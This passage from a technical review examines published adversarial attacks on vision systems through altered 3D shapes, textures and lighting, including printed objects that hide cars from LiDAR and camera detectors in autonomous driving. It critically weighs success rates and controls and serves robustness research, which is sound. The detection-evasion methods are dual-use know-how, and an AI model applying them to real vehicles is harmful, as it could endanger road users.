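4. Put the altered mesh into the original scene, render it with the photorealistic program and run the classifier on the result.

The light estimate can't be exact, because distant lights shine equally on every part of the object, whereas shadows and reflections make real illumination vary across it. The procedure still fooled the classifier, which labelled an airliner in an outdoor scene under sky light as a hammerhead shark after the final rendering in Mitsuba. A second demonstration, with an object detector, also succeeded.

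These are single examples without a success rate, so the one airliner result doesn't show how often a targeted attack works. The random changes and the requirement for high confidence may explain why the attack worked here after failing in the direct transfer test.

### Other classifiers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether altered shapes transfer to classifiers not used to make them. They computed 5,000 adversarial examples against ResNet and gave them to four other networks. The altered shapes fooled SqueezeNet in 71.1 per cent of cases, AlexNet in 70.3, VGG in 58.9 and DenseNet in 40.1. The DenseNet rate is well below the 100 per cent that Xiao and colleagues achieved with direct access to the network.

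This ranking roughly follows the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, where AlexNet and SqueezeNet are the least accurate of the four and DenseNet is the most accurate. Liu and colleagues chose scenes that their classifier labelled correctly before the attack, but they don't mention checking this for the other four. If AlexNet had already mislabelled some of the unaltered renderings, its 70.3 per cent would include errors that the attack didn't cause.

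All the classifiers attacked in these tests are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters, and they date from 2012 to 2017. The attacks' success rates may not hold for later classifiers.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The best evidence on them comes from *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, in which Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed colour and shape together. They reconstructed 100 objects from photographs taken from several sides, using a neural radiance field (NeRF). A NeRF is a small neural network that stores the colour and density of each point in space. They turned each reconstruction into a mesh, and their attack altered the part of the NeRF that produces the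 colours and moved the mesh vertices directly.

They computed the attacks against ResNet-101 or DenseNet-121 and tested each object from 100 random viewpoints. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label, which they had drawn at random from the ImageNet labels. They also ran the attack with colour changes alone, which gives an idea of what the change of shape adds for two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16:

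| Network tested | Attack computed on | Colour only | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | ResNet-101 | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Swin-B | DenseNet-121 | 47.6% | 55.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | DenseNet-121 | 35.6% | 36.5% |

Most of the success comes from changing colour. Moving the vertices as well added 5 to 8 percentage points on Swin-B and about one point on ViT-B/16, a gain so small that a different set of 100 objects might well reverse it. Across the ten networks that the attacker hadn't used, the average gain was 4.3 points for attacks computed on ResNet-101 and 6.4 for those computed on DenseNet-121. On ResNet-101 itself, adding shape changes lowered the success rate from 91.6 to 89.0 per cent.

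Huang and colleagues published no success rates for shape alone, but they found that shape changes that had to look natural hardly ever produced an arbitrary target label. Their task was much harder than Xiao and colleagues' task, which may explain why the two findings seem opposed. Xiao and colleagues needed one of six labels from one camera, while Huang and colleagues needed an arbitrary ImageNet label from viewpoints all around the object.

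Huang and colleagues also tested an extended version of the attack by Xiao and colleagues, which changed vertex positions and colours directly, with no limit on the colours. It produced the target label in 99.9 per cent of images on ResNet-101, the network used to create the attack, but in only 2.9 per cent on Swin-B and 2.4 per cent on ViT-B/16. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits peculiarities of one network. Changing thousands of vertices separately makes overfitting easy. Their own attack changes the NeRF's colour network, which affects many points together, and this coupling seems to be why it transferred to other networks.

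Targeted attacks by Huang and colleagues also transferred to a different renderer much better than the shape attacks of Xiao and colleagues. When Huang and colleagues rendered the objects in Blender, attacks computed on ResNet-101 still succeeded on 50.0 per cent of images with Swin-B and 48.2 per cent with ViT-B/16. Colour probably explains this too, because a dark spot painted on a surface stays darker than its surroundings under almost any light, whereas the effect of tilting a mesh face depends on the light's direction.

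They also had ten of the ResNet-101 objects 3D-printed in colour and filmed them in front of three backgrounds. Depending on the background, ViT-B/16 gave the target label in 38 to 64 per cent of frames and Swin-B in 63 to 72 per cent. In a digital test, they gave 300 renderings to BLIP, an image-captioning model, and 32.3 per cent of its captions contained the target label. Neither test separates the effect of shape from that of colour.

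The same problem affects the evidence on CLIP, a model that compares images with text and can therefore choose among any labels the user writes. *AdvIRL* (Nguyen, Ergezer and Green, 2024) attacked a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network, using only the model's outputs. A reinforcement-learning program adjusted all 13 million parameters of a NeRF, so both shape and colour could change. CLIP labelled the altered truck a cannon in 15 of 20 images and the altered horse a triceratops in 8 of 20. The paper describes the changes as aimed at texture, and it covers only a handful of scenes, too few to establish a general success rate.

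Other recent work with similar names or tools doesn't fill the gap. *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack* (2024) targeted a version of CLIP built on ViT-B/16, but it rebuilt the 3D object from altered photographs. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) used the name MeshAdv for a texture attack, with the transformer Swin-Tiny as a stand-in for the victim, so a recent result under that name may not concern shape. *Tex3D* (2026) also altered texture, to attack models that control robots from camera images. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) did alter shapes, but it attacked detectors rather than classifiers.

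As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a success rate for vertex displacement alone against a vision transformer, a CLIP-type model or a vision-language model that takes images as input. The nearest experiment is in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), where Liu and Cheung attacked PointLLM and GPT4Point, two models that describe objects in words from point clouds instead of images. Liu and Cheung had full access to the models and moved the points, spreading each displacement over neighbouring points to keep the surface smooth.

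GPT-4 scored each description from 0 to 100 according to how many of the object's attributes were correct. The most effective untargeted attack pushed the model's internal representation of the object away from the original one. It lowered GPT4Point's average score from 48.4 to 9.9 and PointLLM's from 46.6 to 26.4.

Making the models give a chosen description was much harder. The score for agreement with the attacker's text rose only from 4.2 to 27.7 on GPT4Point and from 4.0 to 9.6 on PointLLM, even though the attacker moved the points further than in the untargeted attack. On PointLLM, the average distance between the original and altered clouds was about eight times that in the untargeted attack. Liu and Cheung suggest that the models' internal representation of 3D shapes is irregular, which makes it hard to steer towards a particular point in it.

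These results show that moving an object's points can seriously disrupt a language model's description of it, but not how a model that takes images would respond. Most vertex attacks on image classifiers exploit shading, which a point cloud doesn't have.

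## Adversarial shapes against object detectors

Unlike an image classifier, an object detector has to find each object in a scene, draw a box around it and label it. Attackers usually want the detector to miss an object, which requires lowering more than one probability.

YOLOv3, the detector that Xiao and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a grid and predicts several candidate boxes for each cell. Each candidate has four coordinates, a probability for each class, and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. A grid of 13 by 13 cells with three boxes each, for example, yields 507 candidates. The detector drops candidates with low scores, and where several confident boxes cover the same object, it keeps only the highest-scoring one. If an attacker suppresses only that box, the next best takes its place, so the attack has to lower the scores of every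 box that could detect the object.

### Loss functions for hiding an object

Xiao and colleagues used a disappearance loss, which they took from a 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues:

L_adv = max over z and b of H(z, b, y′, g(I))

Here g(I) is the detector's output for the image I, and H is the probability that box b in grid cell z shows an object of class y′, the class the attacker wants to hide. The loss is the highest of these probabilities, so once it falls below the detector's threshold, every box for that class is below it too. At each step, only the highest-scoring box supplies a gradient. If two boxes score 0.9 and 0.8, the attack lowers the first score until it drops below 0.8, then starts lowering the second. The maximum is taken over the whole image, so to hide only one of several chairs, the attacker would have to restrict it to the cells near that chair.

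Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, used a sum instead:

L_adv = −Σ IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s)

Each candidate box y has a confidence s, and y* is the true box. The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is their overlap divided by the total space they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The sum includes only boxes whose confidence and IoU both exceed 0.1. Each of these boxes contributes a gradient at every step, and for the same overlap, the gradient with respect to confidence is seven times as large for a box with confidence 0.9 as for one with 0.3. The drawback is that the sum can fall while one box stays above the threshold.

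### Hiding furniture with a reshaped rabbit

Xiao and colleagues first tested their loss in a synthetic room with a desk, a chair, one distant light and weak ambient light. They put the Stanford Bunny, a standard test mesh of a rabbit, on the desk. By changing only the rabbit's shape, or only its colours, they made YOLOv3 miss the desk or return no detections. The rabbit's shading can affect the scores for objects around it because the network computes each grid cell's scores from a much larger part of the image than the cell itself.

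For the second scene, they took a real outdoor photograph of a dog and a bicycle, estimated the light from the sky, and rendered a mesh into the picture under that light. One altered shape made the detector miss the dog, and another made it miss the bicycle. In a third scene, they didn't know the light or the camera position, so they estimated them with the procedure they had used for the airliner. After a final rendering in Mitsuba, YOLOv3 missed the leftmost chair. For the outdoor and Mitsuba scenes, they also show the result with an unaltered mesh in the same place, which rules out the possibility that simply adding an object caused the misses.

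These demonstrations show that a reshaped object can hide its neighbours from a camera-based detector in a single image, when the attacker has full access to the network. They include no success rate, so how often the attack works is unknown. The same group's near-perfect rates against classifiers are weak evidence of how often it would work against detectors.

### Why LiDAR attacks change the shape

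A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and times how long each takes to return. The time gives the distance, which together with the direction gives one point in space. Paint hardly affects the timing, so Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that attackers may have to rely on shape alone. The scanner also records the strength of each reflection, which depends on the material. Cheng and colleagues set that value to zero for every point to test geometry by itself, partly because different scanners record it differently.

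To compute an attack, the attacker places a mesh in a recorded scan and simulates the laser beams. For each beam that hits the mesh, the program records the nearest point of impact and deletes the background point that the mesh now blocks. The detector receives the combined point cloud, and the program backpropagates the loss gradient through the detector to the points and then to the vertices.

The last of these steps is simpler than for an image. Suppose a beam with direction d hits a triangle with normal n, and the triangle's corner v moves by δ. The measured distance t then changes, for small movements, by

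Δt = λ · (n·δ) / (n·d)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of that corner at the point of impact. The point can only slide along its own beam, which is why an attacker can't produce an arbitrary point cloud with a solid object. If a whole face moves outwards by 1 centimetre, a beam that strikes it head-on returns a point 1 centimetre closer, and a beam that strikes it at 60 degrees to its normal returns one 2 centimetres closer. Outlines are a problem here too. When an edge moves across a beam, a point appears on the object or vanishes from it, and the formula misses the jump.

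### Printed objects on the road

Cao and colleagues designed their attack, LiDAR-Adv, against Apollo, Baidu's autonomous driving platform. They took the beam directions from a real road scan so that the simulated points would have the irregular spacing of a real sensor.

Apollo sorts the points into vertical cells and gives its neural network summary values for each cell, such as the number of points and the greatest height. A count doesn't change when a point moves within its cell and jumps when the point crosses into the next one, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Cao and colleagues replaced it with a soft count that changes smoothly as the point moves. In one dimension, a point three tenths of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the first cell's count and 0.3 to the second's. In three dimensions, the point is shared among eight cells.

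Because of the soft count, an object that fooled the smoothed version of Apollo didn't always fool the real one. The attack therefore used a steeper function instead, which stays closer to true counting but still has a usable slope.

After the network runs, Apollo groups cells with an objectness above 0.5 into obstacles. It keeps an obstacle only if the average confidence of its cells exceeds 0.1 and it contains more than three points. To hide an object, the attacker has to make it fail these tests. In one example from Cao and colleagues, Apollo detects an ordinary box but misses an adversarial object of similar size. They also tried to make Apollo detect the object but give it a wrong label of their choice. In their comparison, the gradient method produced smoother objects than an evolutionary search.

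They then 3D-printed the objects and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past them. They report that the objects consistently misled the car's detection system. This is direct evidence that such a shape can still fool a detector after being printed and scanned by a real sensor. It is more limited evidence about driving, because the attack considers one frame at a time. Tu and colleagues also criticise the experiment for fitting each object to a few specific frames and for using a private collection of only a few hundred frames.

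*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes another attack that uses 3D-printed objects at the roadside. The attack's developers tested it in a driving simulator with Apollo and on real roads.

### One object for every car roof

Tu and colleagues wanted a single shape that would hide any car carrying it. They chose to put it on the roof because other traffic rarely blocks the roof from view and people do strap furniture and canoes there. To find the roof in a scan, they fitted a car model to the car's points and took its top 20 centimetres. They then computed one mesh over all the cars in the training part of KITTI, a public collection of driving scans. They excluded cars with fewer than ten points, which left 6,864 for training and 6,544 for testing.

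The main detector attacked, PIXOR, divides space into small blocks and records only whether each contains a point. This blocks the gradient, so the attack used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best mesh from each round and combines pairs of good candidates to make new ones. The resulting object, placed on the roof, hid 77.3 per cent of cars. Against a variant of PIXOR that records point density and so lets the gradient through, the figure was 80.9 per cent. A random object on the roof caused only a small drop in accuracy. In the attack figures, a car counts as hidden unless the detector places a box with an IoU of at least 0.7 as seen from above, so cars that are detected but poorly localised are included.

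The shape's success depended heavily on the detector. When Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR a second time from a different random start, the object computed for the first copy hid 53.9 per cent of cars from the second. Against PointRCNN and PointPillar, two detectors that process the points differently, the object computed for PIXOR succeeded 20.1 and 8.2 per cent of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the other cars use would succeed much less often than 80 per cent of the time. Training the detector with random shapes on car roofs also made the attack much less effective.

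### One shape against a camera and a LiDAR

Many autonomous cars combine cameras with LiDAR, on the assumption that one sensor will detect what the other misses. An adversarial shape can attack both at once, because changing a surface alters its shading in the image and the distances the laser measures. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) introduced MSF-ADV, an attack of this kind on the combined system. As in LiDAR-Adv, the optimisation had to work around non-differentiable steps, here in both the simulated sensors and the cell features.

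The objects were 3D-printed and placed in front of a real camera and a real LiDAR in a miniature setting. The object evaded both sensors at 17 or 18 of 20 random positions (85 to 90 per cent). With so few positions, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 100 per cent. In the collision tests, cars never hit the control object, an ordinary traffic cone. The miniature test shows that the shape works on real sensors from more than one position, but not what happens when a full-sized car approaches at speed.

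Hull and colleagues list two other attacks on systems with both sensors. Both attacks also add a texture to the reshaped mesh, so their success can't be credited to shape alone.

### The 2025 re-examination and its plain sphere

Cheng and colleagues found the results in this literature hard to compare. Few groups had shared their code, they had used different scanners, and each had tested only a few detectors. Some had measured accuracy with full 3D boxes and others only with boxes seen from above. Earlier researchers had also paid little attention to the attack's loss function. Many detectors propose boxes in a first stage, then refine and rescore them in a second, and attackers had usually targeted the proposals.

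Their standard states the problem as a search for the mesh that minimises a misdetection loss over many scans, subject to a test of whether the mesh is physically feasible. Box limits and smoothness penalties stand in for that test. They define success as the relative fall in a detector's average precision, a score that combines how many cars it finds with how many false alarms it raises:

success = (p₀ − p_a) / p₀

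where p₀ is the precision without the object and p_a the precision with it. The protocol asks for this figure both in 3D and from above, along with the object's volume, its footprint, its smoothness and the distance its vertices have moved. It covers recorded data and simulation. It leaves out physical tests because they are costly and there is no standard for them.

The most useful part of the study is a control. Before optimisation, the object is a sphere flattened to 1.4 metres across and 1 metre high, and Cheng and colleagues also measured what this plain shape does on a car roof. PhyAdv is their name for the attack of Tu and colleagues. On KITTI, the 3D precision of five detectors fell by the following shares:

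| Detector | Plain sphere | PhyAdv | Attack of Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 26.3% | 36.3% | 44.0% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 22.4% | 35.2% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 7.0% | 32.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.5% |

A good part of the effect comes from simply having a large object on the roof. On PV-RCNN, the sphere was more effective than PhyAdv. The optimised shapes still outperformed the sphere on every detector, by 8 to 20 percentage points.

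Measured from above, the same attack lowered precision by only 8 to 24 per cent, and the sphere lowered it by 1 to 10 per cent. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the detector includes part of the object in the car's box. If it makes the box of a 1.5-metre-high car 70 centimetres too tall, the 3D overlap falls to 68 per cent, just under the required 70, although the car's position on the road is right. For collision avoidance, precision measured from above is probably the better guide.

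In the re-examination, losses that lower the boxes' confidence usually did better than losses that push the boxes away from the car. On PointPillar, the confidence losses reduced precision measured from above by 23 to 26 per cent, while the others reduced it by about 16 per cent. The choice of stage mattered less than the criticism of earlier work suggests, and on Voxel R-CNN it made almost no difference. Tuning seems to have mattered more. Cheng and colleagues used the same type of loss as PhyAdv with their own optimiser and step size, and reached 46.5 per cent on PointPillar in 3D, compared with 36.3 for PhyAdv with its original settings. Part of their advantage in the table probably comes from a better search.

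When they moved the objects from KITTI to scans from CARLA, a driving simulator, the advantage of the optimised shape shrank or disappeared:

| Detector | Plain sphere in CARLA | Attack of Cheng and colleagues in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 47.0% | 46.1% |

Cheng and colleagues present the CARLA results as good transfer, but for three of these four detectors an attacker could have used the sphere and skipped the computation. The transfer to those three mainly reflects the detectors' trouble with cars that carry something big. Cheng and colleagues also found that objects with a larger footprint transferred better between detectors when precision was measured from above, which fits this explanation.

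The physical test used a small car, a 3D-printed object and a real LiDAR. The paper reports that the attack worked but gives no success rate.

### Camera detectors and the part played by colour

Some driving systems use only cameras. A bird's-eye-view detector combines images from several cameras into one top-down map of the surroundings and places its bounding boxes on that map. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) attacks such detectors with an object that stands next to a vehicle without touching it, to disrupt the detection of that vehicle.

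The object begins as a grey cylinder 2 metres high and 60 centimetres across. The optimisation may change its colours and move each vertex by up to 10 centimetres. The loss lowers the detector's confidence at a vehicle's position, pushes the predicted box away from the true one, and makes the detector's internal map differ from its map of the undisturbed scene, which encourages false detections elsewhere. Li and colleagues optimised a single design over 28,130 moments from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras, and tested it on 6,019 others. In the main tests, they placed up to 15 copies in a scene, each 10 centimetres from a corner of a vehicle.

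Although the method optimises both shape and texture, shape contributes very little. Li and colleagues tested the two separately on a detector called BEVDet. Its mean average precision was 0.309 in the original scenes and 0.263 with grey cylinders. Reshaping the cylinders lowered it to 0.252, a drop of 4 per cent from the grey-cylinder score, while colouring them lowered it to 0.136, a drop of 48 per cent. Doing both lowered it to 0.130.

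This is consistent with the rabbit demonstrations, in which Xiao and colleagues fitted each shape to one picture under known or estimated lighting. The cylinder had to work in thousands of scenes and from many directions, and it often filled only a small part of a low-resolution picture. Those conditions favour changing the paint over slightly tilting the mesh faces.

For the physical test, Li and colleagues kept the cylinder's shape fixed and printed only the texture. Next to a real vehicle, the printed cylinder shifted the predicted box or produced a false second vehicle, while a grey cylinder in the same place did neither. These results are example pictures, and they don't test the effect of changing the shape.

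*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 3D meshes of a person and a coat to design an attack on detectors that use thermal cameras. It kept the shape of the meshes fixed and optimised only the positions and orientations of 36 insulating squares inside the coat. The squares look cold to the camera, so they act like a pattern painted on the coat. People who wore the coat evaded the detector YOLOv9 in 80.1 per cent of indoor images, compared with 26.5 per cent for a coat with randomly placed squares.

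### Sensors, frames and distance

The percentages for different sensors measure different things (cars hidden, positions evaded or precision lost), so they can't be ranked against one another. Each study's own control still gives some indication of how much optimising the shape helped. It clearly helped against LiDAR on KITTI, where the baseline was a large plain object, but barely helped against bird's-eye-view detectors that use cameras. Researchers have shown shape attacks on real LiDAR scanners several times, and on a real camera and LiDAR together at 20 positions in a miniature setup.

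A moving car scans its surroundings many times a second, and some systems, such as Apollo, track objects from one frame to the next. An object that hides a car in 80 per cent of frames might therefore not hide it for long. If the detector's misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 11 per cent. But misses of the same car probably come in runs, so the true figure could be much higher. Tu and colleagues treat each car in each frame as a separate case, so their results don't show how long a car would stay hidden.

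Cheng and colleagues came closer to real driving by running traffic scenarios in CARLA with PointPillar as the detector. When a car cut into the lane, average precision was 0.61 without an object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the optimised shape. When the system followed another car, the figures were 0.67, 0.56 and 0.37. In these scenarios the shape did matter. With added sensor noise, the sphere alone lowered precision in the cutting-in scenario from 0.73 to 0.41, and the optimised shape lowered it to 0.19. These scores measure only detection, not whether the simulated car would have braked in time.

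Detectors that combine several frames offered little protection against the cylinder of Li and colleagues. With realistic occlusion and an IoU threshold of 0.3 for detection, it hid 45.4 per cent of the vehicles that BEVDet had found next to grey cylinders. For BEVDet4D, a version that also uses earlier frames, the figure was 43.8 per cent. The cylinder stands still in the scene, so the earlier frames contain the same pattern.

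Distance affects both LiDAR and cameras. The LiDAR that recorded KITTI has a vertical spacing of about 0.4 degrees between scan lines, or 14 centimetres at 20 metres. About seven lines cross a 1-metre-high object at that distance, and only three or four at 40 metres, so the details of the shape matter less with distance. The coloured cylinder worked better on distant vehicles. It hid 36.6 per cent of vehicles within 20 metres of the camera car, a distance covered in about 1.4 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour. It hid 78.1 per cent of those between 20 and 40 metres away and 92.9 per cent of those between 40 and 60. Distant vehicles fill few pixels, and the detector is probably less sure of them even without the cylinder.

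The cylinder also has to stand near its target. Li and colleagues trained one at half a metre from the vehicle, and its success rate fell only from 44.4 to 40.4 per cent when they moved it to 3 metres. But a single cylinder placed at random between 7 and 27 metres from the camera car hid 17.5 per cent of vehicles, even when nothing blocked the camera's view of the cylinder.

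## Computing adversarial lighting through a renderer

Most mesh attacks on image classifiers work by changing how the surface is shaded. An attacker can also change the shading by altering the light instead of the object. Liu and colleagues did this with the same differentiable renderer they used to alter shapes.

### Distant light as a function on the sphere

An object receives some amount of light from each direction around it. If the surroundings are all far away, they look the same from every point on the object, so a single function u(ω), which gives the light arriving from direction ω, describes the lighting of the whole scene.

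A detailed panorama takes hundreds of thousands of numbers to store. Spherical harmonics shorten the description, much as a few overtones can describe a musical sound. The light is approximately a weighted sum of these fixed, smooth patterns Y_lm:

u(ω) ≈ Σ_l Σ_m U_lm Y_lm(ω)

The order l sets how fine the patterns are, and each order has 2l + 1 of them. Order 0 is a constant, which represents equal light from every direction. Order 1 has three patterns, one for each of the x, y and z axes. Each is bright on one side of the sphere and dark on the opposite side, so their weights together set the main direction of the light. One of the five order 2 patterns is brighter at both poles than around the equator, and higher orders consist of ever smaller patches. Every pattern except the constant is negative in places, where a positive weight subtracts light.

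Liu and colleagues used orders 0 to 6, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 = 49 patterns. Each pattern has one weight for red, one for green and one for blue, so their lighting attack has 147 weights. Separate weights for each colour let an attacker alter the colour of the light as well as its direction.

### Why most of the 147 numbers barely matter

A matte face collects light from the whole hemisphere in front of it, weighted by the cosine of the angle to its normal, which averages out fine detail in the lighting. If an attacker replaces one distant lamp with two lamps of half the strength, 10 degrees to either side, every face that both new lamps reach keeps cos 10°, or 98.5 per cent, of its former brightness. The object therefore looks almost the same, even though the panorama is quite different.

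In spherical harmonics, the averaging multiplies each order by a fixed weight A_l:

brightness = albedo × Σ_l Σ_m A_l U_lm Y_lm(n)

where n is the face's normal. The weights in the table follow from a formula in the appendix of Liu and colleagues, scaled so that order 0 has weight 1:

| Order | Numbers, in three colours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 |
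| 4 | 27 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 33 | 0 |
| 6 | 39 | 0.016 |

Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan (2001) showed in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* that the nine patterns of orders 0 to 2 reproduce the shading of a matte object with an average error of 1 per cent. They proved in a companion paper, *On the Relationship between Radiance and Irradiance*, that odd orders above 1 have no effect.

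A symmetry explains the zeros. In an odd-order pattern, the value in any direction is the negative of the value in the opposite direction. The cosine weighting, max(0, n·ω), is the sum of ½(n·ω) and ½|n·ω|. The first part is purely order 1, so its product with a pattern of any other order sums to zero over the sphere. The second part has the same value in opposite directions, so its product with any odd-order pattern also sums to zero. A pattern of order 3 or 5 therefore adds as much light as it removes, however the face tilts.

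Of the 147 numbers, 27 therefore determine almost all of the shading, 66 have a slight effect and 54 have none. The attacker effectively controls only those 27, fewer than the 30 coordinates of ten movable mesh vertices.

Liu and colleagues argue that spherical harmonics keep the lighting realistic because natural light contains little fine detail. They cite the 1 per cent result, but that result concerns matte surfaces. The sun is a small, very bright disc that takes high-order harmonics to describe, and a polished object would reflect it as a sharp highlight. On a matte object, smooth shading is realistic under almost any distant light, provided nothing casts a shadow on the object.

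### The update rule

The attack starts from real light measured in a eucalyptus grove and repeatedly applies

U ← U − γ · ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂U

where C is the classifier's cost, I the image and γ the step size. From the brightness formula, the derivative of a pixel with respect to U_lm is albedo × A_l × Y_lm(n). That is simply the brightness the pixel would have if the pattern Y_lm, with weight 1, were the only light. To get the gradient for one coefficient, the program multiplies this picture by the classifier's gradient, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products.

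These pictures don't depend on the current light, so the attacker can compute all 49 once for each view and then get the image under any new light by summing them with new weights. A lighting attack is therefore a pixel attack in which the change to the image must be a weighted sum of 49 fixed pictures for each colour. An ordinary pixel attack on a 224 by 224 image can change 150,528 values independently.

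The derivative is this simple because the renderer makes three simplifications. It assumes surfaces are matte, so the camera's direction doesn't affect the shading. It models only a single bounce of light, so the brightness of a point doesn't depend on the brightness of other surfaces. It also assumes light sources are distant, so one set of coefficients works for the whole object. The shading therefore depends only on the normal and the 147 numbers.

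The gradient is exact for this simplified renderer, even at the silhouette, because changing the light does not move any outlines. The vertex attack's gradient misses the jumps in colour at moving edges. Liu and colleagues found an adversarial example in less than 10 seconds, while the earlier method of Zeng and colleagues took 12 minutes.

In one example, the classifier's prediction changed from "tiger shark" at 77 per cent to "tench", another fish, at 81 per cent. In another, it changed from "T-shirt" at 86 per cent to "miniskirt", which led only narrowly, by 28 per cent to 21.

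The rule allows u(ω) to become negative in some directions, which no real lamp can achieve. With only orders 0 and 1, this happens once the directional weight exceeds 58 per cent of the constant weight. Higher orders can offset the negative values, so the limit is higher when all 49 patterns are available.

### Restricting the light to a real sky

To keep the lighting closer to real outdoor light, Liu and colleagues also tried the Preetham skylight model, a formula fitted to atmospheric data. Its three parameters are the sun's height, the sun's compass direction, and the turbidity, which describes how cloudy or hazy the air is. A 112-term polynomial converts the height and turbidity into each harmonic coefficient, and a rotation accounts for the compass direction. The chain rule then has one more factor, the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the three parameters.

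Liu and colleagues found adversarial examples harder to obtain here, and attributed this to the small number of parameters. The model ties the colour of the sky to the sun's height and the haze, so the attacker can't make the light green, or brighten the left side of an object without moving the sun. If a classifier is weak against greenish light from below, an attacker can't exploit that with these three parameters. In their published example, the classifier gave neither "missile" nor "wing" more than 49 per cent confidence, so it was probably easy to switch from one label to the other.

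With so few parameters, an attacker doesn't need gradients. Varying the sun's height and direction in steps of 5 degrees, with ten levels of turbidity, gives 12,960 skies. Testing them all would also show what fraction fool the model, which a single successful attack cannot show.

### How often the attack succeeds

Liu and colleagues could always fool the classifier, a ResNet-101 trained on photographs, when they set no limit on the change. With a limit of 0.1 on each coefficient, optimised light succeeded in 61.0 per cent of cases and random light in 9.1 per cent, according to *Adversarial Geometry and Lighting using a Differentiable Renderer*, the first version of their paper.

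A gap of this size is unsurprising. Suppose the loss is linear in the 27 effective numbers and they all matter equally. An optimised change moves each number by 0.1 in the harmful direction, for a total of 2.7. If a random change draws each number uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is 0.3, one ninth as large.

A limit of 0.1 permits a visible change. If a white face has its normal along the z axis and a brightness of 1 appears as level 255, the coefficients of orders 0 to 2 can change the face by up to 61 levels, more than three times the 18 levels that Zeng and colleagues allowed. The coefficients of orders 4 and 6 can add only about 4 levels.

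Lighting computed to fool ResNet also fooled networks that the attacker had not used, with success rates of 81.2 per cent on AlexNet, 78.6 on SqueezeNet, 65.0 on VGG and 43.5 on DenseNet. These rates are 3 to 11 percentage points higher than those for the altered shapes. As with the shapes, they may overstate how well the attack transfers, because some of these networks may have mislabelled the object under the original light too.

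The difference is much larger for new viewpoints. Light computed for one view fooled the classifier in 29.4 per cent of the other views, compared with 0.6 per cent for altered shapes. When the attacks were computed for five views, the rates were 64.2 and 3.6 per cent.

Adversarial lighting can carry over to new camera angles partly because a matte surface looks equally bright from every direction. If the attacker's light darkens the left flank of a shark, the flank is darker from every camera that can see it. The light also reaches the side that the training camera never saw, whereas the vertex attack leaves that side unchanged. The smooth lighting patterns also alter the shading over broad areas, and these changes remain visible when the camera turns slightly. A change in the colour of the light affects every view.

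Alternatively, the light may have become so dim or strange that the object was hard to recognise from any side. In their training experiment, Liu and colleagues stopped each attack after 30 steps to avoid extremes "such as turning the lights off". Testing whether people still recognised the objects under the altered light would separate the two explanations. Without such a test, the 64.2 per cent is good evidence that a single lighting condition can work from many views, but weak evidence that it can do so while the object remains easy to recognise.

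### Training on adversarial light

Liu and colleagues also used their attack to improve a classifier, and they tested the result on real photographs. They trained a network called WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one of which is oranges. They compared three training sets:

1. CIFAR-100 alone.
2. CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered images of oranges under random light.
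3. CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered images of oranges under adversarial light.

The additions made up about 0.2 per cent of the training data. The program recomputed them in every pass through the data, so the adversarial light targeted the network's current weaknesses. Early in training, slight changes of light were enough to fool the network. Later the attack needed large changes, and sometimes it failed to fool the network within the 30 steps.

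For the test, Liu and colleagues lit real oranges with a projector and took 500 photographs. The network trained on CIFAR-100 alone recognised 4.6 per cent of them. Adding the randomly lit renderings to the training data raised this to 40.4 per cent, and adding the adversarial ones instead raised it to 65.8 per cent. Each figure is an average over five trained networks. All three versions scored about 77 per cent on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so adding the renderings did not reduce accuracy there.

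Adding rendered oranges accounted for 36 points of the improvement, and making the light adversarial added another 25. The settings suggest that adversarial light didn't help only because it differed more from the original than the random light did. The random light changed each coefficient by up to 0.5, which typically gives a total change of about 1.5 across the 27 effective numbers. If each adversarial step had a length of 0.05, thirty steps could also cover a distance of at most 1.5.

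A bigger problem is that every test photograph showed an orange. A network that labelled any oddly lit object on a plain background "orange" would have scored 100 per cent. The ordinary CIFAR-100 test wouldn't reveal this flaw, because few of its pictures look like that. Photographs of apples or balls under the same projector would have shown whether the network was doing this.

The experiment also covers only one class of object, one laboratory setup and one type of network. The projector could light the oranges only from a limited range of directions, so the photographs don't reproduce the full adversarial light. They show better recognition under unusual light, but not resistance to an attacker who controls the lamps.

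### Later renderers and the missing attack

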